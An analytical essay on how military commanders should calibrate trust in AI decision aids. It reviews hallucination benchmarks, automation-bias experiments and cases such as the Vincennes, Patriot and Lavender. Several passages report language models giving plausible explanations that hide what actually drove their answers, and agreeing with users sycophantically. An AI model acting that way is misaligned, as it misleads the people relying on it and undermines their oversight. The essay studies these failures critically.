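The wording of a forecast matters as much as the number. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the framework, contrasts two ways of presenting the same figure. A system could display a 90% chance of an uprising, or it could report that in 90% of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The second wording is better because it prompts the commander to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. She should also ask how the analysts chose the indicators. If they picked whatever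 past uprisings had in common, the 90% may be a poor guide to the next case even if it fits the past ones well.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can reveal a mistake that would not be apparent from a score. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a US Air Force officer's study of language models in military decisions, describes a system that highlights the phrases in a mission report that led to a threat assessment. If the highlighted phrase refers to last year's exercise, an analyst can reject the assessment at once.

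Probasco and colleagues warn that language models invent justifications that match what users expect, and that these can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. They cite two experiments. In one, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. In the other, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than with only the answer and a confidence score.

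The participants in the second experiment were not soldiers, and both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer models may give more faithful reasons, but a commander would need evidence that hers does. Until she has that evidence, a persuasive explanation should not raise her estimate of p by much.

Perry doubts that commanders should demand explanations during a battle, partly because people can't reliably explain themselves either. A company commander may attribute a manoeuvre to terrain and doctrine when fatigue and fear influenced it more. Perry would have commanders rely on earlier vetting during the fighting and trace the model's reasoning afterwards. This seems right for written reasons, which take time to read and prove little. But a list of the reports and images behind a recommendation, with their dates, takes seconds to read, and an analyst can open the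 items. It could reveal an outdated database entry, which would be easier to miss in a fluent paragraph.

### Language models that guess and agree

A language model's factual errors usually read as well as its correct statements. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they could decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question it could not answer would score 0%, and one that always guessed wrongly instead would score 100%.

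Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, but the model's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Carbon at medium effort and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 4%. Earlier rates are not strictly comparable with these because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in late October.

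Suppose a staff officer has worked with Argon for months and learned that it usually declines when it has no answer. If a contractor replaces it with GPT-6.2 Astra but keeps the same interface, her trust will no longer be calibrated, because she can infer little about the new model from her experience with Argon. Carbon's two results suggest that even a change of settings can matter.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model the best choice, however. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is about 13% of those it tries to answer, and its hallucination rate is about 57%. A model that answered only half the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would get only about 4% of its answers wrong,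 but it would leave 48 questions in every 100 unanswered. A staff drafting a summary that someone will check might prefer Fable. The cautious model is safer for finding out whether a building is on the list of protected places, provided that an officer looks up the answer when the model declines.

The test covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, but has no military questions. It also measures recall, whereas a staff would often give the model reports to work from. A staff can make its own version by writing 100 questions about its files, including 30 whose answers are not in the files, and counting how often the model invents something.

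Language models also tend to agree with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Perry describes as giving users the answers they want rather than objective facts. If a commander writes that she expects an attack from the north and asks for an assessment, the model may agree because she said so. Two officers can check for this by asking the same question in separate sessions, one suggesting north and the other south. If the model agrees with both, its agreement is not evidence for either direction.

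### Perry's scoring of language models

Perry tries to assess models for military use as a whole, much as a commander would assess a lieutenant. The measures fall under three headings. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, privacy and robustness to messy or unfamiliar input. Control covers transparency and accountability. Perry weights each measure between 0.8 and 1.5, with the highest weights on factual knowledge and on accuracy when a prompt is designed to mislead. Privacy has the lowest weight because secure military networks already protect the data.

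Models from OpenAI and Meta performed best. Mistral's small model ranked second for internal knowledge but did poorly on nearly everything else, so a commander who had seen only its internal knowledge ranking would have badly overrated it.

The ranking itself is of little use to a commander now. Perry took the results from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark that did not test military tasks and covered models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are far behind those in use in late 2026. Perry compared the models by judgement rather than multiplying the results by the weights, because the measures use scales too different to combine. The weights therefore show Perry's priorities but do not produce a total that someone else could recalculate. There are no results for control. Perry proposes two new measures for it and, until they exist, wants people to assess it through simulations, red-team exercises and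 interviews.

Some of the weights are debatable too. Resistance to sycophancy gets only 1.1, yet Perry hopes that language models could act as devil's advocates in staffs where rank discourages dissent. A model that agrees with the general cannot do this, so resistance to sycophancy should have a weight near the top for this use.

### Pfaff's alternative to reliability

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability, meaning accurate and repeatable results under expected conditions, is the wrong basis for trusting some kinds of output. Pfaff, who also led the War College study of Scarlet Dragon, accepts reliability as a standard for identifying vehicles, because people can in principle check whether a vehicle is a tank and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. Nobody can check a plan or a forecast of enemy intent in advance, and people may still disagree about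 it afterwards. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff uses John Kay and Mervyn King's terms for the two kinds of question, calling those with a right answer "puzzles" and those without one "mysteries".

Pfaff's second objection applies even to puzzles. Following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right and their own skills fade.

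Pfaff would instead judge how well the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures fits its environment in three respects. Representational fit is whether the arrangement detects the relevant facts and presents them clearly. Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the situation and can guide action. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback then changes the picture of the situation and the reasoning about it. Commanders and staffs assess all three in each decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding is starting to diverge from events.

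Suppose a brigade's planning aid forecasts that the enemy will cross a river within three days. To check representational fit, the staff could take ten things that patrols found that morning and count how many were already on the map. To check inferential fit, they could ask for two rival explanations of why the enemy has moved bridging equipment, and for what they should expect by tomorrow under each. To check adaptive fit, they could measure the hours between a report that contradicts the plan and a change to the plan. An ordinary staff could do all of this, and after a few weeks the commander would know whether the arrangement was getting better or worse.

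A commander who judged a system by its fit would still not know whether to believe a particular forecast. Pfaff's article gives no measures or thresholds for fit, so two commanders could look at the same results and disagree about whether it was good enough. The standard is more useful for deciding whether to keep using a system, or how to reorganise the staff around it, than for deciding whether to act on one recommendation.

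The line between puzzles and mysteries is also less sharp than Pfaff's argument needs. Checking a vehicle is possible in principle, but IAPS points out that people under time pressure find it hard to verify recommendations independently. Conversely, a staff can check some forecasts against what happens. If the aid makes 50 forecasts of river crossings at 70% each and only 20 crossings happen, it is overconfident. But forecasts also change what people do. If the commander reinforces the river bank and the enemy stays away, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have prevented the attack. Plans are even harder to judge, since nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone. Pfaff's argument is therefore strongest for plans and for forecasts that the commander acts on, and weaker for short-term forecasts of events that she cannot influence.

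Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and notes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison suits a plan for moving supplies, where a staff can fail, learn and try again. It is a poor fit for targeting, because civilians suffer much of the harm from failures. For tonight's river crossing, the commander can ask which plan would still be tolerable if the forecast were wrong. If the brigade can guard the most likely crossing point and keep a reserve that could reach the others in time, she does not have to decide how much to trust the forecast.

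## Experiments on over-trust and under-trust among military personnel

A commander may know how well a system performs and still follow it too readily or dismiss it too quickly. Few researchers have tested how military personnel decide whether to follow a system's advice. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2025 experiment at West Point, the US Army's military academy, as the first direct evidence of how prone a military group is to automation bias. In 2024, an Australian team ran a different kind of test on trainee officers. Most other studies asked people how much they trust AI but did not observe how they used its advice.

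### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets took part, out of 529 invited through a compulsory course in international relations. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds and found out after each one whether they were right.

Each cadet then completed ten scored rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. The first five pictures partly obscured the features, and the last five hid one feature completely. After answering, the cadet usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then keep her answer or change it.

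The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022 for a nine-country survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, they chose civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. They sorted the responses into four outcomes.

| | Changed the answer to match the advice | Kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
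| Advice was wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The analysis covers only the AI advice given in the first five rounds, when people could check the features for themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), a statistically significant difference. Both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians.

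### What the percentages measure

Kahn and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These figures are about twice as high as the earlier ones because the earlier ones, such as the 3.9%, are shares of all the scored trials, including those in which the AI was right.

A rough check confirms this. If half the advice was wrong, as the random assignment suggests, the cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times (8%), while the civilians received it about 796 times and followed it 143 times (18%). The published figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians).

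The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often a person will be misled when the aid is wrong. The lower figures also depend on how often the aid is wrong.

The same check casts doubt on the figures for rejecting right advice. If half the advice was right, the cadets rejected it in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%, and the civilians in 718 of about 796, or 90%. In most of these trials, the participants had probably already given the right answer, because people who had made a mistake would be unlikely to refuse correction nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues appear to count a cadet as averse to the algorithm if she identifies an enemy aircraft, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps hers, although she has not rejected any advice. The number of cadet trials also suggests this, because 516 is about how many times 236 cadets would have received AI advice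 in five rounds, whether or not it contradicted them.

A person can only reject a correction if her first answer was wrong. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the scored rounds were as accurate as in practice, right advice contradicted the cadets about 59 times and the civilians about 380 times. The two groups could therefore differ greatly in aversion despite the similar percentages, and the published counts are not detailed enough to show whether they do. The counts also do not support the conclusion by Kahn and colleagues that both groups discounted right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

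The result for wrong advice is more reliable. There were two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets were probably right more often at first, which gave them more chances to be misled, but they made fewer of these errors.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at judging its advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One went further in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The experiment compared people at West Point with people who were not there, and did not train anyone to evaluate AI.

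Some of the results fit the training explanation. All West Point cadets learn about AI, and these cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on two questions about how it works. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response was sensible, because an officer should give more weight to a tested system.

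But the two groups differed in many other ways. The civilians did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets did it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is fair about the task but less convincing about attitudes to a machine's advice. They attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to the three years between the surveys.

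The difference in skill is a bigger problem. The civilians were right in 52% of the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing obscured, when guessing would have given about 50%. Many of them either did not understand the task or did not try. A person who is guessing has little reason to defend her answer and some reason to accept help from a system described as well tested. The civilians' apparent automation bias may therefore partly be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

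The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The same analysis also weakens the training explanation. After the researchers accounted for each person's group, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. One would expect them to be less likely to do so if learning about AI protected the cadets.

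West Point also selects its students. More cadets studied science or engineering (59% against 36%), more were men, and they expected to use such systems in their careers. Any of these differences could make people more careful. To test the training itself, researchers would have to randomly assign some cadets to receive it, for instance as practice with an aid that contained planted errors.

### Whether a little knowledge of AI is misleading

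The training explanation draws on an idea from the 2022 survey. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it well. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. Horowitz and Kahn tested the idea on 9,000 adults, scoring each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 on an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience.

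The results seem to fit. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. However, these figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who change their answers more often accept more good advice as well as more bad advice, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily indicate over-trust.

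The fall in the rate at the top of the index is also uncertain. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and the highest score on the index was 0.86. The published coefficients imply a rate of about 19% at that score, close to the rate for people with no background. The 16% figure appears to be the rate for a score of 1, which nobody had.

The curve doesn't clearly explain the cadets' behaviour either. According to the fitted formula, people with a score of about 0.42 change their answers most. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, but they changed their answers only a little over half as often as the young civilians. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets beyond the peak. Attributing the cadets' results to knowledge of AI therefore means relying on those averages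 rather than the formula.

A smaller result in the survey's appendix provides better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted the changes of answer that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

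### Trainee officers and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each participant played a gunner who used a remote weapon 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 filmed clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. They could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first.

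In some clips the stranger had a gun, and in others a camera or a phone. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or sex. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those an AI detection aid puts on objects, which could be right or wrong. A decision counted as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the participants relied on what they could see. They contrast this with the common predictions that such aids will reduce mistakes and that soldiers will follow them blindly, because both predictions assume that soldiers pay attention to the aid.

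The labels had no effect, but other results suggest that the clips were hard enough for labels to help. In the clips with a camera or a rifle, participants did much worse when the stranger held a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time for a rifle and 29% for a camera in the higher-resolution clips. They would then have shot most of the people holding cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes if participants had believed it.

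Before the experiment, Dobos and colleagues told participants that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading. They accept that this warning may have led some participants to ignore the labels entirely, and also suggest that people are more comfortable with their own eyesight than with an unfamiliar tool. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone received the warning. Giving it to only half the participants would have shown how much it mattered.

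The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the higher-resolution clips with a rifle or a camera, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error was wide. Correct labels could have raised the odds of a correct decision by half, or lowered them by a third, compared with the average clip. The result is therefore weak evidence that labels have no effect, but it counts against the prediction that young officers will shoot whatever the machine marks as armed.

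### What officers say they trust

Experiments on more senior officers have measured their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for the most senior posts. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US forces were using in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust. Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

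On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted systems less when people operated them manually, so less automation did not always mean more trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when the number of deaths was highest. International regulation raised trust, while the use of similar technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

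One officer wanted precision above 95% for any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. If the officer meant that 95% of the system's flags must be right, this is a much stricter demand than classifying 95% of objects correctly.

The officers in Lushenko's experiment judged a technology after reading how many people it had killed and how much it had helped the mission, but a commander has to decide before knowing either. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making, although the officers did not receive any advice or make a decision. The experiment shows which systems officers would approve of, and this may differ from how they would treat a particular recommendation.

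Officers' approval of military AI can also differ from their trust in it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another survey at the same two colleges, which compared attitudes to tactical and strategic AI under human or machine oversight. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that their own services are promoting. If so, the growing number of Maven account holders is weak evidence of how many of them trust Maven.

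Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. These younger respondents trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were more cautious, but they had an aircraft in front of them and their own answers to defend, whereas the students were rating a hypothetical technology.

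Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, questioned the assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people can trust AI in theory and still take a conservative view of how much oversight it needs. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed what follows for training. Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support forms of warfare in which AI directs people. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it without understanding it better. This warning matters for such training because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

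### Trusting a machine that agrees

A pilot study presented at I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation, suggests one poor reason for trust. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians without medical training to choose which casualty to treat in a series of imaginary emergencies. The participants then saw an artificial decision-maker choose between similar casualties and rated how much they trusted it. Some saw its reasons, some had to press a button to see them, and some received none.

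The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the machine had made the same choice as the participant. The researchers had designed dilemmas without a right answer, so agreement did not show that the machine was competent. Participants trusted it more because it resembled them. A commander who reacts the same way will easily come to trust a sycophantic language model.

The evidence on explanations is weaker. Participants who received no explanation gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues write that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the machine, but in their estimates explanations made more difference when people disagreed. That pattern was not significant either. The study is best read as evidence about agreement with the machine. Its participants were not military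 personnel and never had to act on the machine's choices.

### How stated trust and behaviour fit together

The West Point study measured both attitudes and behaviour, and the two did not match. On a general scale of trust in AI, the cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians (0.61 versus 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Individual scores on the scale also did not help predict who would follow wrong advice.

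The answers to individual questions suggest a reason. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more benefits in it, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed. People can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still doubt a particular answer it gives. An armed force that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on an aid will therefore learn more by watching them use it than by giving them a questionnaire.

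Both experiments on behaviour found that trainee officers usually kept to their own judgement when they could see the object for themselves. It is hard to tell whether this was good judgement or stubbornness, because the advice was so poor. At West Point it was right about half the time, no better than chance. The Australian labels may have been no better, if right and wrong ones were equally common. Nobody told the participants this, but anyone who could do the task did best to ignore such advice, so calibrated trust would have meant not relying on it at all. Rejecting the West Point advice was also not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the advice was worse than the cadets' own judgement in the practice rounds.

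An aid that is right 95 times in 100 would be a harder test, because its users would have reason to rely on it and few chances to practise catching its errors. Neither experiment lasted long enough for participants to form a habit of relying on the advice. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Their resistance to advice about an aircraft from an unfamiliar source does not show how they would treat a system that had worked well for them for a year.

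### Conditions missing from the experiments

A senior commander is often in a different position from a cadet looking at an aircraft. She may see options that her staff prepared from evidence she has never examined, so she has no first impression of her own to defend. The last five rounds at West Point came closer to this situation, because one feature was completely hidden and people could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their error analysis for that reason. None of the experiments tested how generals or war college students respond to actual recommendations.

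The participants were also in no danger, and their wrong answers killed no one. Lushenko notes that the war college survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. It is unclear whether these conditions would make people trust the machine more or less. A tired officer may accept its answer to save effort, or may cling to a first impression, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

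The experiments also do not measure omission errors. At West Point, people who received no advice could not change their answers, so the researchers could measure only the harm done by wrong advice. To test for omission errors, researchers could have the aid mark all but a few of the enemy aircraft on a screen, then count how many of the unmarked ones the operator noticed.

Finally, every participant worked alone, while a commander works with a staff. Suppose an analyst and a commander each follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time, as the cadets did. If they judge the advice independently, both will follow it about 0.7% of the time. If the commander approves whatever the analyst accepts, both will follow it 8.3% of the time, the same rate as the analyst alone.

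## Four military cases in which reliance on a machine was at issue

Real operations, unlike experiments, leave an incomplete record of what each person saw and believed. Four cases are often cited in arguments about military reliance on machines: the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003, Israel's bombing of Gaza from 2023, and the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The ship and the missile batteries used conventional software rather than modern AI, but their crews also had to judge how much to trust what their screens showed.

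### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military flights. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers gave permission to fire, and the ship's missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

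Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but Aegis had measured its height correctly, and the tapes showed it climbing steadily after take-off. The tapes also showed that the aircraft sent a transponder code of a kind that airliners use.

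Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft. The tapes don't support this. Military aircraft can send the same kind of code, so the code was evidence of an airliner but not proof. Although the numbers in Rogers's system were right, the crew had given the track a misleading label, "unknown, assumed enemy", which was their standing practice for aircraft coming out of Iran.

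The aircraft's altitude was also hard to follow. The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. A smaller readout gave the altitude but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare each figure with the one before. Rogers relied mostly on what others called out. One operator had picked up a military transponder code, which strengthened the belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty thought the code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airfield's range while the airliner flew on.

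The crew did make checks. They sent radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Someone searched the timetable of civilian flights but missed Flight 655, which had left late. One officer said the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

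Crew members misread Aegis's altitude numbers or remembered them wrongly, and passed the mistake to the captain. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already expect. Writers often describe the case as one of too little trust in a machine that was right, but there is no sign that anyone noticed the altitude reading and expected it to be wrong. Nor was the fault too much trust, since the reading the crew did believe, the military code, was probably accurate about another aircraft.

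O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. This is correct, although a display that showed the aircraft climbing would have made the error harder to make. The Navy's review recommended improving how Aegis displayed altitude.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries killed three friendly airmen. On 23 March one shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane.

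The software classifies the objects it tracks partly by how they move. The Tornado was descending towards the battery, and the software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's crew saw the Tornado displayed as an incoming missile and had about a minute to respond.

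The crew checked by having the system interrogate the aircraft's identification equipment. There was no reply, which seemed to confirm the classification as an enemy missile. An enemy missile never replies, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed, and the board thought this was the most likely explanation for the Tornado. The check was therefore reliable only if the equipment worked on every friendly aircraft in the area. Comparing the track with the wider picture of the airspace would have been a better check, but the battery couldn't do this properly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

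According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screen in the F/A-18 case showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. Nobody decided at that moment to believe the screen, because the crew had already given up the decision to fire by leaving the automatic mode on, apparently without realising what the order would do.

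In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that crews operated Patriot in a largely automatic way and that their training had taught them to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. The task force also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 sorties to each missile.

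With such a low base rate, even a tiny error rate does a great deal of harm. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate looks low, although many of the sorties never came near a battery. Yet friendly aircraft made up 18% of the combined total of two aircraft and nine missiles. The army had designed the automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects coming towards a battery would be hostile, but used it when many friendly aircraft were flying.

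Patriot is the clearest case of too much trust, though the trust was mainly in the procedure. A crew with a minute to act and no link to the wider air picture had little chance to correct it. Only telling crews to be more sceptical would have made them more likely to hold fire against the nine missiles that were real.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, from 2023

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system marks individual people. Much of what is publicly known about their use comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024 for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*.

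Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then approved the use of Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each mark. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

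At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The content of the check matters more than its length. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 marks are right and 100 are wrong, and that ten of the wrong ones are women. Rejecting the women raises the share of right marks from 90% to 90.9%. The other 90 people, perhaps men who share a militant's name or have his old phone, pass the check every time, so it is nearly worthless even if the officer makes no mistakes.

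The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. The military had said earlier that the goal for Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of matches would be reassuring if the analysts worked without seeing the recommendation, but if they saw it first, the same rate could mean that they had stopped disagreeing with the machine.

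Both accounts could be partly true, since a written rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. Abraham's sources described their own work, but outsiders can't check how typical it was. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing records of how long reviews took and how often analysts rejected a mark, but it has not done so.

If the officers' account is right, automation bias explains only some of what happened, because the commanders had measured the error rate and accepted it. Taken at face value, a 10% error rate among the 37,000 people marked means that 3,700 were marked wrongly. Abraham's sources also said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered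 up to 20 civilians, which earlier rules had rarely allowed. It also reported that the military used a crude model to estimate how many civilians were near a target and often failed to review the harm after a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful.

Commanders who expected Lavender to misidentify one person in ten, and found that it did, had calibrated trust. They could be blamed for deciding that this was accurate enough to kill people in their homes. Better calibration would not have changed that decision. They would have decided differently if they had changed their view of how much certainty a killing requires, or of how many bystanders it was acceptable to kill along with one junior fighter.

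### The school in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, a figure from Iranian state media. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gave over 170 in May, and O'Connor gave 156 in November, including 120 children. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children.

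The school stood on what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Futurism reports that *The New York Times* examined old satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. American records still classed the building as a naval facility. Gizmodo, also citing the *Times*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled it as a target and passed the label to Central Command. It also reports that investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had been passed along.

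The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that one analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

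The Decoder adds that the images used for the target were seven years old. Images from about 2019 should already have shown a fence that went up by 2016, and the analyst saw the changes in 2019. If the reports are right, newer images alone might therefore not have saved the school. Somebody also had to compare the images with earlier ones and ask why a naval building needed its own entrance.

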